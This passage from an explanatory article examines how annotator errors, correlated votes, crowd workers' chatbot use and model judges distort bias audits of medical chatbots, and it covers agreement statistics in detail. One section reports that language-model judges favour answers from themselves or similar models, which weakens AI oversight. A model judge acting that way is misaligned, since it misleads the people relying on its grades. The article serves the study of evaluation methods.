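A team that knew a and b for each group could recover the true share by subtracting b from the observed share and dividing by (a − b). For the 50-year-olds in the hidden case, that gives (0.88 − 0.60) / 0.40, or the true 70%. Using one pair of error rates for both ages gives the wrong gap. With 100 answers for each age, annotators in the hidden case accept an average of 18.5 of the 35 flawed answers, or 53%, and correcting both ages with that rate gives a gap of 16 points.

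Such a correction can even increase the error. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models grade two smaller models' answers to biology exam questions. One smaller model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the grades with the same error rates for both smaller models put it 33 and 22 points behind. Using separate rates for each model gave estimates too imprecise to use. Another method, which relied on separately checked answers, correctly put the more accurate model ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. The graders in this study were language models, but the same algebra applies when people grade answers for two age groups.

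### What the annotation question asks

The wording of the form helps predict whether a belief will hide bias or exaggerate it. For example, a chatbot might give two replies to the question "How likely am I to get pregnant?" One explains that the chance falls with age and is lower, but still real, after 40, which is right for a woman in her forties. The other gives a single figure that is right for women in their twenties but wrong for her.

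Levy and colleagues asked annotators "for which ages does the model correctly answer the question?" An annotator who thinks pregnancy ends at 40 will probably leave the boxes for older ages blank, both for a reply that gives a single figure and for one that covers every age. She rightly rejects the first reply for those ages, though for the wrong reason, but she also rejects the second, which is correct. Because she rejects correct answers and accepts no flawed ones, she exaggerates the bias. If the crowd workers whom Levy's team distrusted labelled this way, they would have made the models look more biased against older users than they were.

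If the form asked "Does this answer leave out anybody it should cover?", the same annotator would pass both replies, and the ratings would hide the bias. The same could happen when the user gives her age and the form asks only whether the reply is correct. Suppose a 45-year-old writes that her period is six weeks late, and the chatbot says that menopause is probably beginning but doesn't mention pregnancy. The annotator sees nothing missing, but would notice the omission if the user were 25.

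Instructions can also change the direction of the bias. Telling annotators to be liberal about rare cases should stop them from leaving the older boxes blank, but some may then tick those boxes for flawed replies as well.

### Why more annotators do not cure it

The Condorcet jury theorem, a result from 1785, describes when larger groups make better decisions by majority vote. One condition is that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Another, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, is that voters decide independently. An assumption shared by annotators can violate both conditions.

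Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of missing a flaw, independently of the others. A majority of five misses it if at least three of them do, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%

With 25 annotators, the chance rises to 85%. In answers for 25-year-olds, where each annotator misses only 10% of flaws, a majority vote of five misses fewer than 1%. So in the hidden case, voting makes the labels almost perfect for young users but worse for older users, and the measured gap shrinks further, from 7.5 points to 4.6.

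A team could instead count an answer as flawed if any one of the five annotators objects to it. The team would then miss only 8% of the flaws in answers for 50-year-olds. But if each annotator wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, the five together would reject 23% of correct answers. The measured gap would be 17 points, which is closer to the true gap than the result under majority voting, but both scores would be far too low.

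These calculations assume that annotators make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the mistakes come from a common belief. Suppose instead that 60% of the people a study might hire hold the belief and miss every flaw of this kind, while the rest miss none. If the same five annotators label everything, there is a 68% chance that most of them hold the belief. The study would then report a perfect score for 50-year-olds. Otherwise, it would report the correct 70%. Having the same five people label ten times as many answers would not make the correct result more likely.

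Statisticians often express the effect of correlated errors as an effective number of votes. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, whose votes are worth about ten independent ones. It also shows that majority votes still become more accurate as voters are added, provided the shared influence never makes voters more likely to be wrong than right. In that case, correlation wastes money because the extra votes add little information. A belief that makes most annotators miss a flaw is worse, because adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely.

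Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated effective votes on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine language models were worth 2.2 effective votes, and ten human labels were worth roughly five or six on two datasets of this kind. The human figure may be too high. Kohli treated the majority label of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would not have been counted.

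### Methods that weigh annotators by their accuracy

Researchers can also use a statistical method that gives more weight to better annotators. The best known, from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), doesn't require reference labels. Dawid and Skene tried it on five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. The method commonly starts with the majority vote, estimates how often each annotator errs against that vote, and uses those error rates to recalculate the probable true labels. The last two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

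Dawid and Skene's method can work very well. In a simulation for the 2026 project *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, each item received three labels from annotators of mixed quality, whose error rates depended on the true category. The method recovered 88% of the true labels, compared with 79% for majority voting.

But the simulated annotators erred independently, as the method assumes. More precisely, annotators' responses must be independent given the true label, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024). This assumption allows two annotators to both reject an answer because it is flawed, but it fails if they both accept a flawed answer because they learned the same mistake in the same lectures.

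Suppose five annotators label 100 answers for 50-year-olds, of which 70 are correct and 30 flawed. Four share an assumption that leads them to accept the same 18 flawed answers, and the fifth makes no mistakes. The majority vote therefore counts 88 answers as correct. Measured against that vote, the four make no errors, while the fifth appears to wrongly reject 18 of the 88 correct answers, or about 20%. A method that weights annotators by these error rates gives her objections less weight and assigns more confidence to the 88% figure than a four-to-one vote would suggest.

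Walter and Irwig warned of this in 1988. They used the same kind of model on data from three readers who had looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. By its estimates, the second reader missed 36% of cases and the others 24% and 25%. The second reader may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but the figures would also fit if the other two made the same mistakes.

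With Kohli's nine models and real labels, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. On another dataset it did slightly better than voting, but it never recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to the models' overlapping errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods of this type can keep making errors however many judges vote, even when each judge is better than chance. The paper's own method accounts for which judges tend to agree, and it did better on three real datasets.

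Such a method works only if the labels show some sign of the problem. If every annotator accepts the same flawed answer, the labels look the same as they would if the answer were correct. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, so reweighting their votes could not have corrected those errors.

### When the chatbot and the annotator make the same mistake

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, the new one tends to look worse than it is. For example, laboratories traditionally detect campylobacter, a cause of food poisoning, by growing the bacteria from a stool sample, but this method misses some infections. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, an analysis of 623 samples, found that comparing newer tests with this method made them look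 less accurate than they were. Infections that a new test detected but the older method missed were counted as false alarms.

If a new test tends to miss the same patients as the older test it is judged against, it can look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which, of 100 infected people, the older test detects 50 and the new one detects 80. If their errors are unrelated, the new test finds 40 of the 50 cases the older test detected, so its measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, it finds 48 of the 50, and its measured sensitivity is 96%. The new test still misses 20 infected people, but the older test also missed 18 of them, so the comparison doesn't count those 18 as misses.

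In a bias audit, the chatbot takes the place of the new test and the annotators take the place of the old one. This means that b depends on the chatbot's mistakes as well as on the annotators. Suppose two chatbots are each correct 70% of the time for 50-year-olds. One makes mistakes that reflect the annotators' own assumption, and they accept 60% of these. The other makes unrelated mistakes, and they accept 10%. The first chatbot would score 88% and the second 73%, so the study would favor the one that shares its annotators' belief. (A model judge that errs like the audited model would have the same effect.)

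Standard corrections for an imperfect reference don't solve this. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several corrections in simulations, and all performed poorly when the test and the reference erred together. In the campylobacter study, the model that worked best allowed for shared errors among three tests that use the same kind of chemistry. The researchers had good reason to suspect those three tests, but a team hiring annotators usually doesn't know which of them share an assumption with the chatbot.

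### How wrong the labels would have to be

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) measured this kind of distortion in medical images in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. They trained a model to outline breast tumours on scans and scored, from 0 to 1, how well its outlines overlapped with reference outlines. The gap in scores between age groups was 0.040 when expert radiologists had drawn the reference outlines. It was 0.056, or 40% larger, when the reference outlines came from another program, whose outlines were less accurate for younger women. The researchers call this the "Biased Ruler" effect.

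Most audits have no better labels, but they can still work out how much label error would change their conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Judged by arrest records, which miss people who reoffend without getting caught, Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Only 20 uncaught white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would have been enough to overturn that finding. With a limit on how many could share a score, 30 would have been needed.

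Label errors could also make a tool look biased when it isn't. A second tool, based on sentencing data from Pennsylvania, seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders, but that bias could disappear if about 7% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest. Both calculations assume that the hidden cases fall where they would most easily change the result, so they show what is possible rather than what is likely.

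The same exercise works for the gap between the sexes in Levy's study, where crowd workers rejected one of GPT-3.5's 62 answers for women and ten for men. Suppose the workers recognized every flaw in the answers for women but only half of those in the answers for men. Then 20 of the answers for men would be flawed, and the true gap would be about 31 points instead of 14. If instead nine of the ten rejections for men were mistakes, there would be no gap.

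A small measured gap can leave even more room for doubt. In the hidden case, the study sees scores of 95.5% and 88%. If annotators accept all correct answers and the true score for 25-year-olds is 95%, the true gap depends on how many flawed answers for 50-year-olds they accept:

| Flawed answers for 50-year-olds that annotators accept | True score at 50 | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 8 points |
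| 30% | 83% | 12 points |
| 60% | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 40% | 55 points |

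## What happens when models do part of the judging?

Annotators can share a chatbot's assumptions without having used a chatbot, since people and models learn from many of the same textbooks and websites. But a model can also affect the labels directly. A crowd worker may ask a chatbot for the answer, a research team may show annotators a model's suggested labels, or a model judge may replace the annotators. The model's mistakes can then end up in the reference labels used to check for them.

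### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

The first estimates of chatbot use by crowd workers were high. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts of medical papers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, June 2023). Using a program trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries, they estimated that chatbots had helped to write 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a rate of about a third among 168 Prolific workers (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a further experiment, the estimate fell from 28% to 16% when the team told workers not to use a chatbot and showed them the abstract as an image, which they could not copy. Of the 31 workers who left strong evidence of chatbot use, only 11 admitted it.

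Summarizing is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so those figures probably overstate the problem for annotators who mostly tick boxes. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured ChatGPT use across all kinds of Prolific studies. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records and looked for exchanges in which ChatGPT had supplied part of a response. Although 68% of these people had used it for a study at least once, it had helped with 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 people.

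At that rate, a study with five annotators would have about a 5% chance of including one who used ChatGPT. The true rate could be higher, since three-quarters of the 408 also used other chatbots, and the team did not have those histories. It could also be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. Annotators may use chatbots more when grading medical answers than in the average study, since assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks.

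Chatbot use among survey participants varies widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. Copying and pasting and participants' own admissions suggested that 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk used a chatbot. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have been clicking at random, including on the question about AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found text probably written by a chatbot in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and made the detection tool.

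Detection works worst on the choices and ratings that annotators give. Prolific's check for behavior such as pasting and switching tabs works only on free-text questions, but about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved fixed responses like these. The check also wrongly flags people whose task requires outside sources, so it could penalize an annotator for looking up a drug dose on a hospital's website.

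Even on free text, many of a good detector's flags are wrong when chatbot use is rare. In its own tests, Prolific found that 98.7% of the responses its check flagged came from a chatbot, and that the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of human responses. If 10 of 1,000 submissions were chatbot-assisted, the check would wrongly flag about six of the other 990. Even if it caught all ten assisted submissions, only 63% of its flags would be right.

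Many researchers do not check whether crowd workers use a model to write their answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing answers written by a model, and only five of them had used detection software. Workers also risk little by using a model. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI, and the researchers running those studies had approved and paid for every one.

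If a bias audit has few annotators, even one who uses a chatbot to do the grading can affect the results. When Levy and colleagues hired crowd workers, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, one of the models they were auditing. There is no evidence that any of their workers used it, but one who did would have been using the model to grade itself.

### Annotators who see a model's suggestion

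Research teams sometimes save time by showing annotators a model's label, assuming the annotators will correct any errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested that assumption with a made-up disease. Participants judged whether a patient was ill by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. A fictitious AI system gave them correct advice on 50 of 60 pictures and wrong advice on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The participants then classified more pictures without advice.

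The table shows how often people misclassified the 40/60 pictures. It includes a later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), in which Vicente and Matute told some participants how reliable the system was.

| Group | Errors in the first part | Errors in the second part, without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment: never saw advice | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, second experiment: saw advice first | 35% | 18% |
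| 2023, third experiment: saw advice first | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, first experiment: advice, no information about reliability | 29% | 19% |
| 2026, first experiment: told that 80% of the advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 2026, first experiment: told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |

People who had never seen the advice rarely made these errors, so the pictures were not especially hard. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants noticed that the system made mistakes, and many followed it anyway. Practice did not prevent the errors either, since participants in that experiment who worked alone first made errors on 7% of the 40/60 pictures, and on 37% once the advice appeared.

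In the 2026 study, the differences between the three groups were no longer statistically significant after the advice stopped. Warnings seem to help, but in another experiment in that study, people who had read a warning still made more errors than people who had worked without advice.

A model that suggests labels in a bias audit could mislead annotators in the same way. If its labels are right for most answers but consistently wrong about those for older users, annotators will learn to trust it from the labels it gets right and may then accept the wrong ones. The participants in these experiments were students and Prolific members working on an invented disease, and clinicians who know the subject may resist bad advice better. Still, clinicians in MDHJudgments often changed their verdicts after reading comments, and some of those changes may have been mistakes.

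*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied the question in real labelling work. Crowd workers labelled 200 quotes from each of two collections, with five people per quote. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw a model's labels presented as "suggested tags", as tags from AI, or as colored highlights in the text. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what people reveal about themselves in several languages, cites that experiment as a reason to worry that suggestions can anchor annotators. Its own annotators therefore saw the model's labels only after recording their own. Comparing the two sets of labels was still useful because the model caught some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. Recording the first label separately takes little effort and shows how often the suggestion changed someone's mind and in which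 direction.

### How closely model judges match clinicians

Model judges can come close to clinicians on some tasks, depending on the judge and what it grades. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, had three specialists score seven models' answers to 25 questions about rare disorders of the lymphatic system. Six model judges then scored the answers for accuracy. The correlation with the specialists' average scores ranged from 0.51 for a small DeepSeek model to 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

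However, GPT-4 had an advantage because it had written the reference answers that the judges graded against. The team chose GPT-4's answers because the specialists had rated them highest, at 4.77 out of 5, and left them out of the set to be graded. This was a sensible way to save specialists' time, but any mistake in those answers became part of the standard for grading the others, and GPT-4 was probably the judge least likely to detect it.

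In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the easier job of grading how strongly an answer urged the user to see a doctor. Two doctors graded 240 of the same answers. On answers by Claude Sonnet 4, weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the doctors was 0.60, slightly above the doctors' agreement with each other (0.58). On answers by Grok 3, it was 0.42, compared with 0.71 between the doctors. The team had picked GPT-4o from five candidates because it did best on these 240 answers, so its agreement on new ones would probably be a little lower.

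Judges can also be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. Afrasyab's model judges accepted more answers than the doctors did. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG*, by contrast, found that four models were better at rejecting wrong answers to medical exam questions than at accepting right ones. The gap ranged from about 9 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to more than 40 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. A team therefore cannot use another study's error rates to correct its own judge.

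### Judges that favor similar models

A model judge may have particular trouble grading answers from a model like itself. Afrasyab tested this with the shortened HealthBench conversations in a study published in July 2026 and funded by his own company. Four models each answered 50 conversations and then graded all 200 answers. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted as dealing properly with the missing information.

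| Model that answered | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was also more lenient with the other models' answers, accepting about 5 points more of them than the other judges did, so general leniency leaves about 11 points of the 16-point gap unexplained. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, but third, behind Grok, when all four models judged. It stayed third whichever single judge Afrasyab removed.

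The evidence for favoritism is only suggestive. The effect was not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. To test all four models together, Afrasyab compared the real pairing, in which each judge is matched with its own answers, with every other way of pairing the four judges with the four models. The real pairing showed the largest effect of the 24 possible pairings, which gives a p-value of 0.04. Because the study included only one model from each company, it can't show whether a judge favors its maker's models or just a familiar style of answer.

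*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports the second explanation. The study compared judges' scores with how similar each judge was to the model it graded, based on what the two get right and wrong. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because good models resemble other good models, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not be enough if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

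Adding more judges doesn't solve this either, because their errors overlap (Kohli's nine models were worth about two independent votes). In Afrasyab's study, all four judges accepted 31 of the 50 answers that clinicians also labelled. The stricter of the two independent clinicians rejected eight of those 31, and the more lenient one rejected five. The panel came closer to the stricter clinician when an answer needed all four votes to pass than when a two-two tie was enough, though 50 answers are too few to settle which rule is best.

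### When the choice of judge changes the finding

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) varied both the model that answered and the model that judged. They generated mental health questions from invented patients who differed in gender, race and writing style, and collected about 29,000 answers from three models. Three judges then labelled each answer by whether it suggested managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or getting tests or a specialist.

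The judges hardly agreed, with an average kappa of 0.118. A Llama model labelled nearly every answer as suggesting both home management and a visit to a clinician, while the other two judges, Olmo and Qwen, were much stricter. For answers written by Llama, Olmo's labels showed that patients who wrote with little detail were told to see a clinician more often than patients who wrote carefully, but Qwen's labels of the same answers showed the reverse. Both differences were statistically significant, so a team using only one of these judges would have had no reason to doubt its result.

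The labels about treatment did not differ significantly by gender or race, whichever models answered and judged. The abstract mentions significant differences by gender and race for some pairs of models, which presumably come from the judges' counts of false statements and omissions. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether those differences came from the answers or the judging.

All of these models were small, with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger judges agree far better: the four in Afrasyab's study reached a kappa of 0.65. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. This would show when a finding depends on one unusual judge, but not when it depends on an assumption that all the judges share.

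### Candidate errors and the ones a judge passes over

A model judge is most useful when people check what it finds. If it flags a sentence about a drug dose, a clinician can look up the dose and accept or reject the flag. GPT-5 found many errors in MDHJudgments that the first readers had missed, and clinicians confirmed most of them. Even a judge that raises many false alarms can help, as long as the people checking its flags feel free to reject them.

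When a model judge doesn't flag an answer, the result is much harder to interpret than when it does. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 100 errors, of which 60 are ordinary mistakes such as wrong doses and 40 come from ignoring older users. A judge that also tends to ignore older users flags 42 of the ordinary mistakes but only four of the others. Clinicians check all 46 flags and confirm every one, but errors about older users make up 9% of the confirmed list instead of 40%. The judge has helped the team find wrong doses but missed most of the bias that the audit was meant to measure.

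A team can look for this problem by asking people to grade a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, without telling them its verdict. The sample should include enough answers for each age group, sex or race under study, because a low overall rate of missed errors could hide a high rate for one group. The check works only if these people don't share the judge's assumption.

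## What do agreement statistics show, and what do they miss?

Researchers often defend their labels by reporting how well the annotators agreed, but many don't report agreement at all. Of 14 earlier studies with expert annotators that Bologna and colleagues reviewed, only four did. Agreement measures reliability, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the labels are correct. The result also depends heavily on the formula. In the study by Pfohl and colleagues, agreement among physicians was 0.79 by one formula and 0.06 by another, on the same labels.

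### How the statistics work

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With three or more annotators, researchers average it over all the pairs. The measure is easy to understand, but annotators can agree without reading the answers. Two annotators who each tick "correct" on a random 90% of answers will match on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

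Several other measures correct for this kind of luck. They take the form

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label the same items. It calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. If one marks 90% of answers "correct" and the other marks 80%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. *Beyond kappa* (1999) explains that this calculation assumes the annotators' reports are statistically independent.

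Randolph's kappa works for any number of annotators. It sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of labels, so 50% for two labels and 33% for three, regardless of how often the annotators used each label. This assumes that an annotator who guesses would pick every label equally often, which is unlikely if the annotator has noticed that nearly all the answers are fine.

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

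alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

where the expected disagreement is what random pairs drawn from the whole pool of labels would produce. Alpha copes with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a five-point scale, it can treat 1 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 against 5. Because it pools everyone's labels, it assumes that annotators are interchangeable. (Alpha has a reputation for complicated calculations, but Gwet has proposed a simpler procedure.)

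The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for accuracy. In its simplest form it is

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between annotators on the same answer)

Suppose the quality of the answers has a variance of 0.6, and different annotators' scores for the same answer have a variance of 0.4. The ICC is then 0.6. If the team drops the bad answers, the variance in quality might fall to 0.1, and the ICC would fall to 0.2 even though the annotators are as consistent as before. This version of the ICC assumes that annotators' scores vary by about the same amount on every answer, and it counts a consistently strict annotator as a source of disagreement. Other versions ignore differences in strictness.

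### Two sets of 100 answers

Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators label two sets of 100 answers and agree on 90 in each. About half the answers in the first set are flawed, while nearly all those in the second are correct.

| | Mixed set | Mostly correct set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 45 | 90 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 45 | 0 |
| Only annotator A says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
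| Only annotator B says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the mixed set, each annotator ticks "correct" 50 times. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the mostly correct set, each ticks "correct" 95 times. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, slightly above the annotators' actual agreement of 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. Randolph's kappa is the same for both sets because its chance agreement is fixed at 50%.

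Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) lists it among the strongest criticisms of kappa. But the negative value is informative, because each annotator rejected five answers in the mostly correct set and they never rejected the same one. If a team only wants to know whether most answers are acceptable, 90% agreement is reassuring. A bias audit depends on the rejected answers, though, and the annotators disagreed on all ten of them.

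With two labels, alpha has a simple interpretation. Let p be the share of all labels that are "incorrect", and let c be the chance that a second annotator also rejects an answer that the first has rejected. Apart from a small correction for sample size,

alpha = (c − p) / (1 − p)

In the mixed set, c is 90% and p is 50%, which gives 0.80. In the mostly correct set, c is 0% and p is 5%, which gives −0.05.

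Many researchers judge coefficients by Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Journals typically expect at least 0.6. Wong and colleagues consider fixed thresholds unreasonable for crowd workers who judge subjective matters. They say coefficients usually range from 0.2 to 0.4 in studies of whether online discussions are toxic, for example. The mostly correct set suggests another objection to fixed thresholds, since a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators used each label.

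### Agreement on errors and on bias

The same effect appears in MDHJudgments, Cecil and Freedman's dataset of factual errors. The table counts pairs of people who judged the same section.

| | First readers | Clinicians | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reported an error | 313 | 90 | 118 |
| Neither reported an error | 10,859 | 2 | 19 |
| Only one reported an error | 2,045 | 22 | 66 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 81% | 67% |
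| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

When first readers agreed, they nearly always agreed that a section was fine. They reported an error 10% of the time overall, and only 23% of the time when another reader of the same section reported one.

The readers' alpha for whether a section contained any factual claim was 0.79, so they were not careless about everything. Missed errors alone could explain their low agreement on which sections contained errors. Suppose 40% of sections contain an error, roughly the share in which the clinicians found one, and each reader independently finds 21% of the errors and never raises a false alarm. Two such readers would agree on 87% of sections and have a kappa of 0.14, close to the real figures. They would agree on 67% of the flawed sections, but mostly because both had missed the error (62%) rather than found it (4%).

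For the clinicians, "no error" was the rare label, because they saw only sections that there was already some reason to doubt. They agreed with each other more often than the fact-checkers did, but their alpha was lower because it discounts chance agreement, which is high when two people call nearly everything an error. The clinicians' alpha is based on only 114 sections, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.27, so we can't use it to tell which group was more consistent.

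Pfohl and colleagues published alpha and Randolph's kappa for three kinds of annotator who judged whether answers were biased. The table combines "minor" and "significant" bias into one label. The last column is calculated from alpha and the rate of reported bias.

| Annotators | Ratings that reported bias | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Chance that a second annotator also reports bias |
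|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 16% |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 31% |
| Members of the public | 43% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 44% |

The physicians had a much higher Randolph's kappa than the equity experts, but the equity experts had a slightly higher alpha, a difference within the margin of error. The physicians' high kappa comes mostly from answers in which none of them saw any bias. When one physician did report bias, another usually disagreed, so a majority of physicians called only 4 of 238 answers biased.

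The public's kappa of 0.52 does not fit the group's other figures. It would require two people to agree on 76% of answers, but an alpha of 0.02 and a 43% rate of reported bias imply agreement on only about 52%. Because 52% matches the published kappa of 0.52, the paper's table may list percent agreement for this group by mistake. If so, the correct kappa is about 0.04, and the public was the least consistent group by both kappa and alpha.

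Raters using the form for counterfactual pairs judge whether the ideal answers should differ, and the rest of the form depends on that judgment. Alpha for this judgment was 0.28 among physicians and −0.07 among equity experts, so the equity experts agreed no more often than chance would predict.

### Comparing two groups of annotators

High agreement inside a group doesn't show whether another group would give the same labels. Wong and colleagues designed cross-replication reliability to measure this. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that each pair consists of one label from each group:

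cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement between groups / expected disagreement between groups

With one annotator in each group, this is the ordinary Cohen's kappa. Disagreement inside the groups also lowers the result, so the paper proposes a second, normalized version:

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability of group X × reliability of group Y)

Suppose physicians and members of the public each have an internal reliability of 0.4. If the cross-kappa is also 0.4, the normalized value is 1, and the groups differ no more than two samples of the same group would. If the cross-kappa is 0.1, the normalized value is 0.25, which suggests that the groups apply different standards. The team tried the method on four million judgments that annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made about facial expressions.

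Cecil and Freedman used the version without normalization. Its value was close to zero between the first readers and the clinicians, 0.18 between the clinicians and the fact-checkers, 0.23 between GPT-5 and the clinicians, and 0.40 between GPT-5 and the fact-checkers. The two GPT-5 values are probably too high, because the clinicians and fact-checkers had read GPT-5's comments before they finished judging.

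The value near zero covers only the 834 adjudicated sections, most of which were included because first readers had disagreed or had passed something that GPT-5 flagged. It leaves out most of the sections on which the first readers agreed, so it doesn't show that they reported errors at random. Normalizing by each group's internal reliability doesn't help, because those reliabilities come from too few sections. For clinicians and fact-checkers, it gives 0.18 / √(0.05 × 0.15), or about 2.1, on a scale that should stop at 1.

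### How well clinicians agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite OpenAI's estimate that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. In their own analysis, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Physicians therefore agreed on about 78% of cases, which is above OpenAI's range. The two figures probably measure different things, since OpenAI's range is close to the physicians' scores (0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic) on a measure that gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one.

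Physicians judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Agreement on 78% of cases therefore gives a kappa of just under 0.4.

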